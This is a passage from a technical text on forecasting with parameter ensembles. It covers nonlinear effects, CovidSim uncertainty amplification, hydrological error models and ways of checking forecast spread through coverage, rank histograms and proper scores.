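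Running the model at the mean parameter set does not give the mean forecast either. A member that grows faster than average gains more cases than an equally slow member loses, and the gap widens with time. For a single parameter, a useful approximation is

mean forecast ≈ f(θ̄) + ½ f″(θ̄) Var(θ)

where θ̄ is the posterior mean and f″ is the second derivative. At 30 days this gives 2,371, close to the true 2,405. If the response curves the other way, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect, the second derivative is negative and the mean forecast falls below the central run.

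Measurement scientists have a standard procedure for deciding when the linear formula is good enough. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes both the formula and Monte Carlo propagation, which runs a sample from the whole input distribution through the model. The guide uses the Monte Carlo result as the reference and accepts the linear result if the two agree to the accuracy the user needs.

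In the growth-factor model, Gutenkunst's group found that the linear formula greatly overstated the uncertainty in one protein's activity compared with the ensemble, particularly in the first minutes. An experiment that contradicted the model could therefore have seemed consistent with it. The formula relies on the curvature of the fit near the best parameter set. The fit is almost flat there along the insensitive combinations, and higher-order effects further away are what limit them. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that the formula can also understate the spread, which might lead a modeller to reject a model that is consistent with the data. A modeller who already has an ensemble should run it, and keep the linear formula for explaining the result or for models that are too slow to run many times.

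### Thresholds

Thresholds can split an ensemble into two groups. Suppose the forecast for a river's peak level is normal with a mean of 4.0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5. The levee is 4.3 metres high, and a flood over it would cause 100 million dollars of damage. About 27 per cent of the members overtop the levee and the rest cause no damage. The mean damage is about 27 million dollars, although every member produces either zero or 100 million.

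The central run shows no damage, and small changes in the parameters don't alter that, so its sensitivities are zero and the linear formula gives a variance of zero. The true standard deviation is about $45 million. For an evacuation decision, the share of members with water above the levee is far more useful than the mean or the standard deviation.

### Amplification in an epidemic code

CovidSim, the Imperial College London code that informed British policy in March 2020, simulates individual people and their contacts at home, work and school. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues tested how much it amplifies uncertainty in its inputs in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021). They varied 60 of its 940 parameters in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that had an appreciable effect. They gave each of these a uniform distribution, with a range based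 on data or expert judgement, and ran the code 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios. In both, schools closed and social distancing began when weekly intensive-care admissions passed one threshold, and the measures stopped when admissions fell below another.

They compared the output's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean, with the average coefficient of the inputs.

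| Scenario | Thresholds for weekly intensive-care cases (on/off) | Variation of inputs | Variation of predicted deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict control | 60/15 | 0.195 | 0.610 | 3.13 |
| Looser control | 400/300 | 0.195 | 0.387 | 1.99 |

Strict control led to fewer deaths but more relative uncertainty, because the distribution of deaths had a long upper tail. A single run of the current code with the original parameter values predicted about 9,500 deaths after 800 days. The ensemble mean was almost double that, and the tail reached five to six times that number. Three parameters (the disease's latent period, the delay before case isolation, and the effect of social distancing on contacts) accounted for about half of the variance in the strict scenario and two-thirds in the looser one.

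The ratio partly reflects the number of inputs that contribute. If the output were proportional to each of 19 independent inputs, the linear formula would give a ratio of √19, or 4.4, so a ratio of 3 does not mean that the code triples the uncertainty of each parameter. Comparing the ratios of models with different numbers of uncertain parameters would therefore be misleading.

Edeling and colleagues also did not sample from a posterior. They treated the 19 parameters as independent and did not weight the runs by how well they matched the death record. Fitting the model to that record would probably have ruled out many parameter combinations and created correlations that reduce the spread. It might also have shifted the whole ensemble, because neither scenario's distribution captured the observed British deaths well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both scenarios, which suggests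 that the real one began earlier than the original study assumed.

### Forecasting a surge from its first weeks

An epidemic is hardest to forecast before its growth starts to slow. In *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, Shi and Estep (2026) forecast the Omicron wave of COVID-19 in 113 American counties with large universities, starting from 1 December 2021. Their SIR model had four unknowns: the transmission rate, the recovery rate, and the initial shares of people susceptible and infected. They drew parameter sets from wide uniform ranges and reweighted them until the spread of simulated weekly cases matched the spread among the counties in each of the first five weeks.

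The ensemble therefore describes differences between counties, rather than the uncertainty left by one county's data, as a single-county posterior would. The members' forecasts still show how early differences in parameters lead to wider differences later. With 35 days of data, the 90 per cent band matched the counties well for about 40 days. Later, the counties' cumulative cases clustered around 10 per cent of the population, but the forecast ranged from almost no infections to 60 per cent.

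We would expect this from the earlier pairs of β and γ. The first weeks of data mainly constrain the surge's growth rate, and many combinations of the four unknowns give the same growth rate but very different final sizes. Shi and Estep then refitted the model with data up to days 42, 49 and 56. The forecasts improved as they added weeks, and the one from 56 days, by which time the data included more of the slowing, was much more accurate.

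The mean of the 35-day ensemble closely followed the counties' average, so the ensemble was too wide but not biased. Excess width is a safer error than bias for a hospital planner, although a range from 0 to 60 per cent is little help in ordering beds. Because all 113 counties went through the same national wave, the agreement is closer to one successful test than to 113 independent ones.

Forecasts can also miss a turning point if every member keeps its transmission rate constant, because the spread among members then leaves out the effect of a change in that rate. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) reports 14-day forecasts of an outbreak in which the transmission rate stayed at its last estimated value. The forecasts did not predict the early August peak well, and a simple autoregressive model had smaller errors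 around that time. They were well calibrated once the epidemic became more stable.

### Combining parameter sets with weather

River and groundwater models also need future weather, which forecasters usually supply as an ensemble of possible weather series. Running each of N parameter sets with each of M series gives N × M runs. Collenteur, Bogner and colleagues (2025) did this for six wells in Switzerland in *An ensemble groundwater prediction (EGP) system to forecast groundwater levels*. They drew 100 parameter sets from a normal distribution with the fitted covariance matrix and ran each with 51 weather forecasts covering the next 32 days. This gave 5,100 runs per well, and they added an error variance to these runs.

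A small example shows how to divide the variance. Suppose rain raises a well's water level by 0.8 centimetres per millimetre with one parameter set and by 1.2 with another, and that two weather series bring 10 and 50 millimetres of rain. The level then rises by 8 or 40 centimetres with the first parameter set and by 12 or 60 with the second.

| Parameter set | 10 mm of rain | 50 mm of rain | Average |
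|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 cm per mm | 8 | 40 | 24 |
| 1.2 cm per mm | 12 | 60 | 36 |
| Average | 10 | 50 | 30 |

The variance of the four runs is 452. The averages for the two weather series, 10 and 50, have a variance of 400, the part due to weather alone. The averages for the two parameter sets, 24 and 36, have a variance of 36, the part due to parameters alone. The remaining 16 is an interaction, because the choice of parameter set matters more when it rains a lot. Weather therefore accounts for 88 per cent of the variance, parameters for 8 per cent and the interaction for 4 per cent. Statisticians call the first two shares first-order Sobol indices, and Edeling and colleagues used the same measure to rank CovidSim's parameters.

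In the Swiss forecasts, most of the spread also came from the weather, consistently across wells and dates. *Ensemble Predictions* (Collenteur, 2025), a worked example of the method, includes some of the runs for a well at Gossau. On the fifth day of one forecast, five parameter sets run with the first weather series gave levels within 2 centimetres of one another. Five other sets run with the last series gave levels within 4 centimetres of one another, but the averages of the two groups were 11 centimetres apart.

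The total forecast spread varied widely between wells. It was wide at Gossau, where groundwater responds quickly to rain, and much narrower at Kestenholz, where the level changes slowly. At Kestenholz it was almost negligible in autumn and winter. Collenteur and colleagues forecast one month ahead and refitted the model to ten years of weekly levels before every forecast. Their results give little information about forecasts a decade ahead or for wells with short records, where parameter uncertainty could be far larger.

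To separate the spread due to parameters from the spread due to weather, the modeller should run every parameter set with the same weather series. If each set has its own 51 random series instead, chance differences between them add about one fifty-first of the weather variance to the apparent parameter variance, which is enough to mislead when the parameters' real share is only a few per cent. Pairing each parameter set with one random weather series needs far fewer runs and still gives the right total spread on average, but the results don't directly show how much comes from each source.

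Some inputs, such as future government policies or emissions paths, have no probability distribution to sample from. Mixing such scenarios in one ensemble would give them arbitrary weights, and the spread would depend on how many members the modeller happened to assign to each. It is better to run the whole ensemble separately for each scenario, as Edeling and colleagues did with their two sets of control measures.

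## Adding the uncertainty that the parameters do not carry

The most common mistake with a posterior ensemble is to treat the band of its members as a forecast interval for observations. In the trend example with independent errors, the middle 90 per cent of the members at mid-record span a band that contains a new reading only 23 per cent of the time. Ten years after the record ends, the band is three times as wide but still contains only 57 per cent of new readings.

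More training data make the mistake worse by narrowing the band. The table shows how often the 90 per cent band of members would contain a new reading if the errors were independent at every sampling rate.

| Training readings over 30 years | New reading inside the band, mid-record | New reading inside the band, 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23% | 57% |
| Quarterly | 12% | 34% |
| Daily | 1% | 4% |

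With a random error added to every member, the share would be 90 per cent in all six cases.

Statistical training gives little protection against this confusion. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, compared graphs of the uncertainty in an average with graphs of the scatter of individual outcomes. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, then ran three randomized experiments and found that emphasising the precision of estimates can lead to sizeable misperceptions, even among experts. A plot of ensemble members shows the uncertainty in an average, but most people who use forecasts need to see the scatter of individual outcomes.

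### The quantity to forecast

The band of members correctly shows only where the underlying line lies. Suppose the error variance of 1 in the trend example consists of 0.64 from real year-to-year variation and 0.36 from the measuring instrument. "Next year's value" could then mean three different things.

| Target for the first year after the record | Variance | 95% band, either side |
|---|---|---|
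| The underlying line | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| The true value in that year | 0.14 + 0.64 | 1.73 |
| The instrument's reading | 0.14 + 0.64 + 0.36 | 2.09 |

A forecast for someone building a sea wall should leave out measurement error, because the builder cares about the true water level. Similarly, a hospital needs a forecast of actual infections when health authorities report only some of them. But anyone who compares the forecast with later readings has to include the measurement error, or a good forecast will look overconfident.

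A fitted σ usually combines the measurement error with everything the model misses, so dropping the random errors altogether removes too much. Separating the two parts takes outside evidence. River gauges, for example, record the water's height, and hydrologists convert it to flow with a curve fitted to occasional direct measurements of flow. *Critical evaluation of parameter consistency and predictive uncertainty in hydrological modeling* (Thyer, Renard and colleagues, 2009) used the scatter around such a curve to estimate the measurement error for the Horton catchment in New South Wales. The error's standard deviation was 0.4 millimetres of runoff a day plus 8.6 per cent of the runoff, or about 1.3 millimetres on a day with 10 millimetres of runoff.

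### Drawing an error series for each member

The simplest remedy is to simulate the errors from the fitted error model and add them to the runs. With AR(1) errors it goes like this:

1. Take one posterior draw, with its model parameters θ and its own error parameters σ and ρ.
2. Run the model with θ over the forecast period.
3. Start the error series from this member's last training residual if the forecast begins where the record ends. Otherwise draw the first error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
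4. For each later step, multiply the previous error by ρ and add a new random number with variance σ²(1 − ρ²).
5. Add the series to the run. If the fit used transformed flows, add it on the transformed scale and then convert back.

One series per member is enough, because each result is a draw from the predictive distribution. If a slow model limits the ensemble to 50 members, drawing 20 series for each gives a smoother band, but the band is still based on only 50 parameter sets.

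Each member should keep its own σ and ρ because the record does not determine them exactly. This matters most for short records. If σ is unknown and the trend is fitted to only five yearly readings, the correct 95 per cent band is about 1.6 times as wide as one that fixes σ at its usual estimate. With 30 readings, it is about 4 per cent wider.

The series should also keep its autocorrelation, even if the forecaster never looks at it, because someone may later add up or average the values. A member whose slope is too steep is too high in each of the first ten years after the record, so averaging those years barely reduces the parametric spread, while the random errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the 90 per cent band of members without added noise contains the ten-year average 82 per cent of the time, compared with about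 51 per cent for a single year in the middle of that decade. If the errors have a ρ of 0.7, their average has a standard deviation of 0.65, and a forecaster who drew them independently would include only half the noise in the ten-year average.

Residual draws suit forecasts of the quantity the modeller fitted, under similar conditions. But an error added to the output never changes the model's later behaviour, and an error series for streamflow gives no information about the error in other outputs, such as soil moisture.

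### Noise inside the model

The alternative is to add the randomness to the equations as process noise, which King and colleagues' deterministic Ebola fits left out. A chance event today then changes tomorrow's starting state.

In the earlier outbreak example, the daily growth rate has a posterior standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose that each day's growth also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that counting errors are about 20 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, where 0.2 means roughly 20 per cent, the uncertainty from these three sources grows at different speeds.

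| Days ahead | Counting error | Process noise | Growth rate | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.20 | 1.28 |

The counting error stays the same at every lead time because each count has its own error. The process noise grows with the square root of the lead time because each day adds a new shock. The effect of the growth rate grows in proportion to the lead time because an ensemble member with the wrong rate is wrong in the same direction every day. Replacing the process noise with an error of constant size would make the forecast band either too wide for tomorrow or too narrow for next month.

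When the effect of past shocks fades over time, the error from process noise levels off. If a store loses 10 per cent of its water each day and receives a daily random shock with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the error in the store settles at about 2.3s. For this linear store, noise inside the model is mathematically identical to AR(1) errors on the output with a ρ of 0.9, so adding it inside the model would gain nothing. It becomes useful when the response is not linear. A store cannot hold a negative amount of water, and an epidemic runs out of susceptible people, so a shock near such a limit has different consequences from the same shock elsewhere.

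Process noise makes the model harder to fit, because one parameter set no longer gives one simulated record and the likelihood has to average over all the paths the noise could have produced. The modeller has to include the noise in the fit as well as in the forecast. If the fit ignores it, the posterior for the growth rate will usually be too narrow, and adding noise to the forecast won't correct that.

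### Separate error models for rainfall, runoff and structure

A single residual term works as long as the mix of errors stays the same. If the forecast uses a new rain gauge, or a weather forecast in place of measured rain, the old residuals describe the wrong mix. Bayesian total error analysis tries to solve this by giving each source of error its own probability distribution and fitting them together with the river model.

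Thyer and colleagues tested it on the Horton catchment, a hard case because the river is nearly dry most of the time and the wettest of its four gauges gets 86 per cent more rain than the driest. They used GR4J, the four-parameter river model that caused trouble in the joint fits of Evin and colleagues. Two of their four schemes were ordinary and weighted least squares. The other two multiplied the recorded rain by an unknown factor, which varied by storm in one scheme and by rainy day in the other. They trained the schemes on two years of data, or five for some comparisons, and tested them on 13 later years.

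The least-squares schemes missed major flows by about half in training, and many high flows in the test years fell outside their predicted range. The total error schemes did clearly better, although they still underpredicted high flows. Their posteriors were also wider and more believable. When Thyer and colleagues refitted the model with each of the four gauges, ordinary least squares gave narrow posteriors that hardly overlapped. For the capacity of the model's soil store, only 3 per cent of the variance lay within the individual fits, and the rest lay between them. With daily rainfall factors, 88 per cent lay within the fits.

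But the total error schemes overestimated the uncertainty, especially in the test years. One cause is that the measurement error never falls below 0.4 millimetres a day, while this river's average runoff is only about 0.3. Thyer and colleagues think a more general cause is also likely. Their fit had no separate term for errors in the river model, so the rainfall factors could compensate for them. In training, the runoff data help to determine the factor for each large storm. In the test years the factors are unknown, so each member uses random draws from the fitted distribution, and any model error included in that distribution adds extra noise to the rainfall.

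Renard, Kavetski and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a reliable decomposition of predictive uncertainty in hydrological modeling*, studied the Yzeron catchment near Lyon, which had three daily rain gauges throughout the study and 13 hourly gauges in its last two years. They used the hourly gauges to simulate 34 versions of the rain that could have fallen between the gauges, and turned these into a prior for the true rainfall. They represented errors in the river model by letting the capacity of its soil store vary at random over time. They trained five schemes on the last two years and tested them on the six years before.

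| Error terms in the fit | Standard deviation of rainfall factors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One residual term for everything | none fitted | Far too confident above 2 mm a day |
| Rainfall and runoff | 1.54 | Forecast flows consistently too low |
| Rainfall and runoff, with the rainfall prior | 0.30 | Narrowest bands, slightly overconfident |
| Rainfall, runoff and random capacity | not reported | Sampler did not converge |
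| Rainfall, runoff and random capacity, with the rainfall prior | 0.27 | Reliable at all flows, but wide bands |

The drop from 1.54 to 0.27 shows how much error one term can absorb from another. Without the prior, the fit attributed the river model's errors to the rain gauges, which made the gauges look very inaccurate. With both terms free and no prior, the sampler could not separate them. After a million steps, R̂ was still above 3 for several quantities, and some rainfall factors had correlations stronger than −0.9 with the random capacities.

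Renard and colleagues then split the uncertainty of the last scheme by varying one source at a time while holding the others at their most probable values. Errors in the river model contributed most, rainfall errors less, and runoff measurement errors least. On the Horton, Thyer and colleagues had found that rainfall errors dominated. The catchments differ, but the Horton fit also had no term for model error, so it could not have shown that model error dominates. I would therefore trust the Yzeron split more, although two years of data from dense gauges is limited evidence. Both studies either found that parameter uncertainty was a minor part of the total or included it in larger sources.

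Varying a parameter at random also requires checking that the model remains physically plausible. In the Yzeron fit, the store's capacity occasionally fell below the amount of water already in it. The resulting overflow was negligible there, at less than 1.5 millimetres in two years, compared with nearly 300 millimetres of runoff.

### Learning the errors from a second stretch of data

Instead of assuming a form for the errors, a forecaster can measure them on data that the fit did not use. Papacharalampous, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2020), in *Quantification of predictive uncertainty in hydrological modelling*, built a method on this idea. They call the runs of one model with different posterior parameter sets "sister predictions". The method has four steps:

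1. Fit the model to the first stretch of the record and draw many parameter sets from the posterior.
2. Run every set over a second stretch and record each run's errors.
3. Use quantile regression to learn how the percentiles of the error change with the predicted value. This fits a separate line for each percentile, so it needs no assumption about the errors' distribution.
4. In the forecast period, correct each run with the learned percentiles, then average the results over all runs. The average of the 95th percentiles, for instance, becomes the forecast's 95th percentile.

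The first experiments used artificial data, with 1,000 points for the fit, 1,000 for learning the errors and 10,000 for testing. Each experiment used 1,000 parameter sets. The table gives the results of learning the errors from all the runs together.

| True relationship | Fitted model | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, equal errors | straight line | 89.1% | 9.73 |
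| Straight line, errors growing with the value | straight line | 90.5% | 3.75 |
| Curve | straight line | 90.2% | 5.38 |
| Curve | curve | 89.4% | 3.26 |

The straight line fitted to a curve got the right coverage only on average, and its intervals were 65 per cent wider than those of the correct model. The gap between line and curve is largest at extreme inputs, and for an input 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, nearly every outcome would lie above the interval. A learned error model can therefore make a wrong model look adequate in ordinary conditions and still fail in rare ones.

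In a companion paper, Papacharalampous, Tyralis and colleagues (2019) applied the method to 270 American catchments, each with 50 years of monthly data. They fitted a two-parameter river model to the years 1951–1962, learned its errors from 1963–1974 and tested the forecasts on 1975–1999. They used 600 parameter sets for each catchment. On average, the 95 per cent intervals contained 93.2 per cent of the observed flows, and the 80 per cent intervals contained 78.9 per cent.

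In the study by Papacharalampous and colleagues, the error model mattered far more than the ensemble. They scored the intervals by their width plus a penalty for every outcome outside. Replacing an error model of constant variance with quantile regression improved the average score by 17 per cent for the 80 per cent intervals and by 37 per cent for the 99 per cent intervals. Averaging over 600 parameter sets instead of using one improved it by less than 1 per cent, and about half of the single sets did better than the average. Papacharalampous and colleagues still value averaging because nobody knows beforehand which sets will do badly. That is reasonable, but for a model with two parameters and 12 years of data, averaging takes little effort and guards against a small risk. The result fits the advice of Kavetski and colleagues to put the effort into modelling the errors.

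The method leaves fewer years for fitting the parameters, which may be too few if the record is short. It also produces percentiles for each month separately, with no error series linking one month to the next, so it can't give the range for a yearly total.

### Counting the same error twice

The forecast needs σ even though the likelihood already uses it. In the likelihood, σ determines how tightly the past data constrain the parameters, and in the forecast it describes future errors, so using it in both is not double counting. If the likelihood has been weakened because the residuals are correlated, the forecast still needs its random errors, since the weakening corrects only the uncertainty of the parameters.

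The double count happens when a modeller widens the posterior until the members alone cover the observations, and then adds residuals. GLUE users would do this if they added an error term to their runs, since the spread of GLUE's parameter sets already represents all the error. It can also happen with sister predictions. The pooled errors of all the runs include both the random errors and the scatter among the members. If a forecaster added draws from these errors to the individual members and pooled the results, the scatter would be counted twice. With the trend's spread ten years ahead, the variance would be 1 + 0.30 + 0.30 instead of 1.30, and the band 11 per cent too wide. Averaging the percentiles avoids this. Papacharalampous and colleagues point out that the learned errors already include parameter uncertainty, so the method does not need many parameter sets to account for it.

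Widening the posterior is a poor substitute for an error term even when the modeller does it only once. Pernot (2016), in *The parameters uncertainty inflation fallacy*, reviewed the practice in computational chemistry and found that it gives bands of the wrong shape, because the members can spread only where the model is sensitive to its parameters. One of his examples corrects calculated molecular vibration frequencies by multiplying them all by one factor. If the uncertainty of that factor must account for every error, the band widens in proportion to the frequency, however the real errors vary.

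The trend shows the same thing. Suppose a modeller multiplies the posterior variances by 15, so that the members' variance, averaged over the 30 training years, equals the error variance of 1.

| Time of forecast | Standard deviation of the inflated members | Correct standard deviation for a new reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-record | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| Last year of the record | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| 10 years after | 2.12 | 1.14 |
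| 30 years after | 3.70 | 1.38 |

The inflated ensemble matches the errors on average over the training period, but is too narrow in the middle and far too wide in the forecast.

Inflation has the advantage that a modeller can apply the widened parameters to another output of the same model, which is impossible with an error term fitted to one output. Pernot acknowledges this but warns that the widened parameters are not guaranteed to be adequate for that output. For forecasts of the fitted quantity, a separate error term is the better choice. According to *A critical review of statistical calibration/prediction models* (2016), such a term is statistically justified if the residuals show no visible trend.

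If the residuals have a trend, extra variance treats a systematic error as random. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) warns that a larger error variance in the fit may then broaden the posterior without removing the bias. Such cases need an explicit term for model discrepancy.

A rough check for double counting is to compare the average variance of the full forecast distribution over the training period with the mean squared residual. In the trend example, these should be about 1.07 and 0.93. Adding random errors to the inflated ensemble would raise the average variance to 2.

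## Checking the spread against outcomes

To test an ensemble, a forecaster needs past forecasts and the values that later occurred. If those values are measurements, the ensemble members must include random measurement errors, or even a correct posterior will fail the test.

### Coverage at several levels

The quickest test is to count how many outcomes fall inside the central 50, 80, 90 and 95 per cent intervals. With 1,000 members, the 90 per cent interval leaves out the 50 lowest and 50 highest. The table gives the coverage for normally distributed outcomes when the forecast has a single fault.

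| Forecast | 50% interval | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread half as large as it should be | 26% | 48% | 59% | 67% |
| Spread twice as large as it should be | 82% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Right spread, centre wrong by one standard deviation | 33% | 60% | 74% | 83% |

Checking coverage at one level is not enough. Suppose the outcomes follow a Laplace distribution and the forecaster uses a normal distribution with the same variance. The 90 per cent interval still contains 90 per cent of the outcomes, but the 50 per cent interval contains 61 per cent, and 2.6 per cent of outcomes fall outside the 99 per cent interval instead of 1 per cent.

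Coverage also cannot distinguish bias from overconfidence. An unbiased forecast whose spread is about a third too small covers 74 per cent of outcomes at the 90 per cent level, the same as the biased forecast in the table. To tell them apart, the forecaster has to check which side of the forecast the outcomes fell on.

### Where the outcome ranks among the members

If an ensemble is reliable, the outcome behaves like one more member. With nine members, it is then equally likely to take any of ten ranks, from lowest to highest. A rank histogram counts how often each rank occurred. With a large ensemble, forecasters usually record the share of members below the outcome, called the probability integral transform (PIT), and sort these values into equal-width bins.

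The histogram should be flat. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) explain in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability* that forecasters usually read a U shape as too little spread, a dome as too much, and a slope as bias. With half the proper spread, 26 per cent of outcomes would fall in each of the lowest and highest tenths of the forecast distribution. With twice the proper spread, about 0.5 per cent would fall in each. If the forecast were too low by one standard deviation, 39 per cent would fall in the top tenth and 1 per cent in the bottom.

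With few outcomes, a rank histogram is uneven even if the forecasts are perfect. For example, twenty outcomes in ten bins leave more than one bin empty on average. *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020) therefore recommends using few bins when there are few forecasts, perhaps only three, which is enough to show a slope, a U or a dome.

A histogram can be flat because faults in the forecasts cancel. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, describe a forecaster who mixes the true distribution equally with a copy shifted up or down at random by one standard deviation. Every forecast is biased, but the histogram is perfectly flat.

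One-step-ahead forecasts that use all available information should give independent PIT values, so *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) tests the values' correlations at lags of one to four steps as well as the flatness of their distribution. Banks use a similar test to check whether days with losses beyond the forecast limit cluster, and *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) extends it.

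### Spread compared with error

Next, the forecaster can compare the variance among the members with the squared error of their mean. For a reliable ensemble of n members, Dirkson and Buehner give the relationship as

average of (ensemble mean − outcome)² = (n + 1)/n × average ensemble variance

where the variance of each ensemble has n − 1 in its denominator. The outcome scatters around the centre of the forecast distribution with variance σ², and the mean of n members misses that centre by a further σ²/n. If ten members have an average variance of 4, the mean squared error should therefore be 4.4. The correction is 20 per cent for five members and negligible for 841.

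If the members lack measurement error and the outcomes contain it, the forecaster has to subtract its variance from the mean squared error first.

Bias also increases the squared error, so it looks like a lack of spread. The forecaster can subtract the average error first, but if that average comes from the same T cases, the remaining squared error is too small and must be multiplied by T/(T − 1). According to *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024), bias correction from short records systematically affects the comparison.

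An ensemble can be unreliable even when its spread exactly matches its error. Suppose the true value has a variance of 1 from year to year, each member has a variance of 1.44, and any two members have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.537 with the truth. In a large ensemble, the average variance among members and the mean squared error of the ensemble mean are then both 0.576. But in a year when the ensemble mean is 2 units above normal, the outcome averages only 1.5 above it. Dirkson and Buehner show that the rank histogram can also miss this kind of fault, and they advise checking the mean, the variance and the correlations separately.

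A stricter test is to group the forecasts by spread and check whether the errors increase with it. With small ensembles, the slope of error against spread is below 1 even when the ensemble is perfect, because some forecasts have a large spread only by chance. The variance of ten normal members has a sampling error of about 47 per cent. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) compared the slopes in real forecasts for the coming weeks with those expected from ensemble size alone, and found a significant difference over only about 15 per cent of the area.

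### Scores that reward narrow forecasts only when they are right

A forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution of past outcomes would pass the coverage test but tell users very little. Proper scores reward precision as well as coverage. A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hiding uncertainty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the two most common proper scores, the logarithmic score and the CRPS. Lower is better for both.

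For members X₁ to X_m and an outcome y, *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) gives the CRPS as

CRPS = (average of |Xᵢ − y|) − ½ (average of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|)

where the second average is over all m² pairs, including each member with itself. Suppose the outcome is 5.

| Members | Average distance to outcome | Half the average distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 7 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
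| 6, 6.4, 6.6, 7 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The first two ensembles are equally far from the outcome on average, but the narrow one receives twice the penalty. The third is also narrow, and it scores best because it is close to the outcome.

The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the forecast's probability density at the outcome. When the logarithm is base 2, forecasters also call it the ignorance score and measure it in bits. A forecast that scores one bit lower than another gave the outcome twice the density.

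The choice between the logarithmic score and the CRPS matters for parameter uncertainty. For normal outcomes, halving the correct spread worsens the logarithmic score by 1.16 bits on average, while doubling it worsens the score by 0.46. The CRPS instead penalizes doubling more, rising by 16 per cent when the spread is doubled and by 8 per cent when it is halved. A forecaster worried about overconfidence should therefore compute the logarithmic score as well as the CRPS.

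The log score is harder to compute from an ensemble because it needs a density. Smoothing the members into a density curve is unreliable when the outcome lies in the tail. In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) recommend averaging p(y | θ) over the posterior draws instead, which works whenever the error model has a formula. They also stress that scores only compare forecasts with one another. The model with the best score can still be bad, so scores cannot replace the earlier tests.

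### Why the training period flatters the forecast

These tests are misleading when run on the training data, because each reading has pulled the fit towards itself. With the trend's 30 yearly readings and a known σ, the 90 per cent predictive band contains on average 92 per cent of the training readings, rising to 98 per cent with only five readings. PIT values from the training data similarly crowd towards one half, as Tesso and Vehtari (2026) show in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*.

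The problem is larger when the modeller estimates σ from the same residuals. A wrong model then gets a larger σ, so its band still contains about the right share of readings. Good training coverage is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast, just as Ruckert and colleagues' sea-level fits could match the past similarly and still diverge by 2050.

One remedy is to predict each reading from a posterior that leaves it out. The modeller can approximate this by reweighting the existing draws instead of refitting the model for each reading. Tesso and Vehtari show that the resulting PIT values depend on one another, because the fits share nearly all their data, so standard tests of flatness detect faults too rarely. In a time series, the neighbours of the omitted reading stay in the fit and share part of its error. It is safer to fit the model only to the data before each outcome, forecast that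 outcome, then repeat for the next one.

### How much twenty outcomes can tell

For n independent cases and a true coverage p, the estimated coverage has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90 per cent intervals and 20 cases, that is 6.7 percentage points. At least 16 of the 20 outcomes would fall inside the intervals about 96 per cent of the time if the true coverage were 90 per cent, and still 41 per cent of the time if it were only 75 per cent.

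Correlated outcomes provide even less evidence. If the forecast errors are normal with a year-to-year correlation of 0.7, hits in neighbouring years have a correlation of about 0.33. Twenty years then provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and the standard error rises to 9.8 points, so a coverage of 75 per cent would be unremarkable. Reducing the standard error to 2 points requires 225 independent cases, or about 500 correlated ones.

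Errors in the parameters have a similar effect. If a forecaster fits the trend once and checks the next 20 years against it, every year shares the same error in the slope. Even if the yearly errors were independent, the standard error of the coverage over 20 years would be about 9 percentage points.

Rank histograms have the same problem, because forecasts for nearby dates share many of the same shocks and so have similar ranks. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, made 100 forecasts of an artificial series, ten steps ahead, with an ensemble that was reliable by construction. The usual test of flatness gave a p-value of 0.0019, which would have led to the ensemble being rejected as unreliable. A version of the test that allowed for correlation gave 0.72.

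Bröcker proved that the ranks of a reliable ensemble are independent if they are at least as many steps apart as the forecast looks ahead. A forecaster without his test could therefore keep every tenth forecast, though this would leave only ten of the 100. The result requires every forecast to use all the observations available when it is issued, so it does not apply to a river model that runs for years without correction. The errors of such a model may stay correlated for much longer.

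### Good averages that hide failures

If a river forecast's 90 per cent intervals cover 80 per cent of days in a three-month flood season and 93 per cent in the other nine months, their average coverage is about 90 per cent. The forecaster would miss the low coverage in the flood season without checking the seasons separately.

Extremes are harder to check because they are rare. Over 20 independent years, there is an 82 per cent chance that no outcome exceeds a correctly forecast 1-in-100 level. Allen and colleagues point out that no proper score can reliably detect a forecast with the wrong tail. They propose instead comparing the number of outcomes above a high threshold with the number the forecasts implied, then testing whether the amounts by which those outcomes exceeded the threshold match the forecast distributions.

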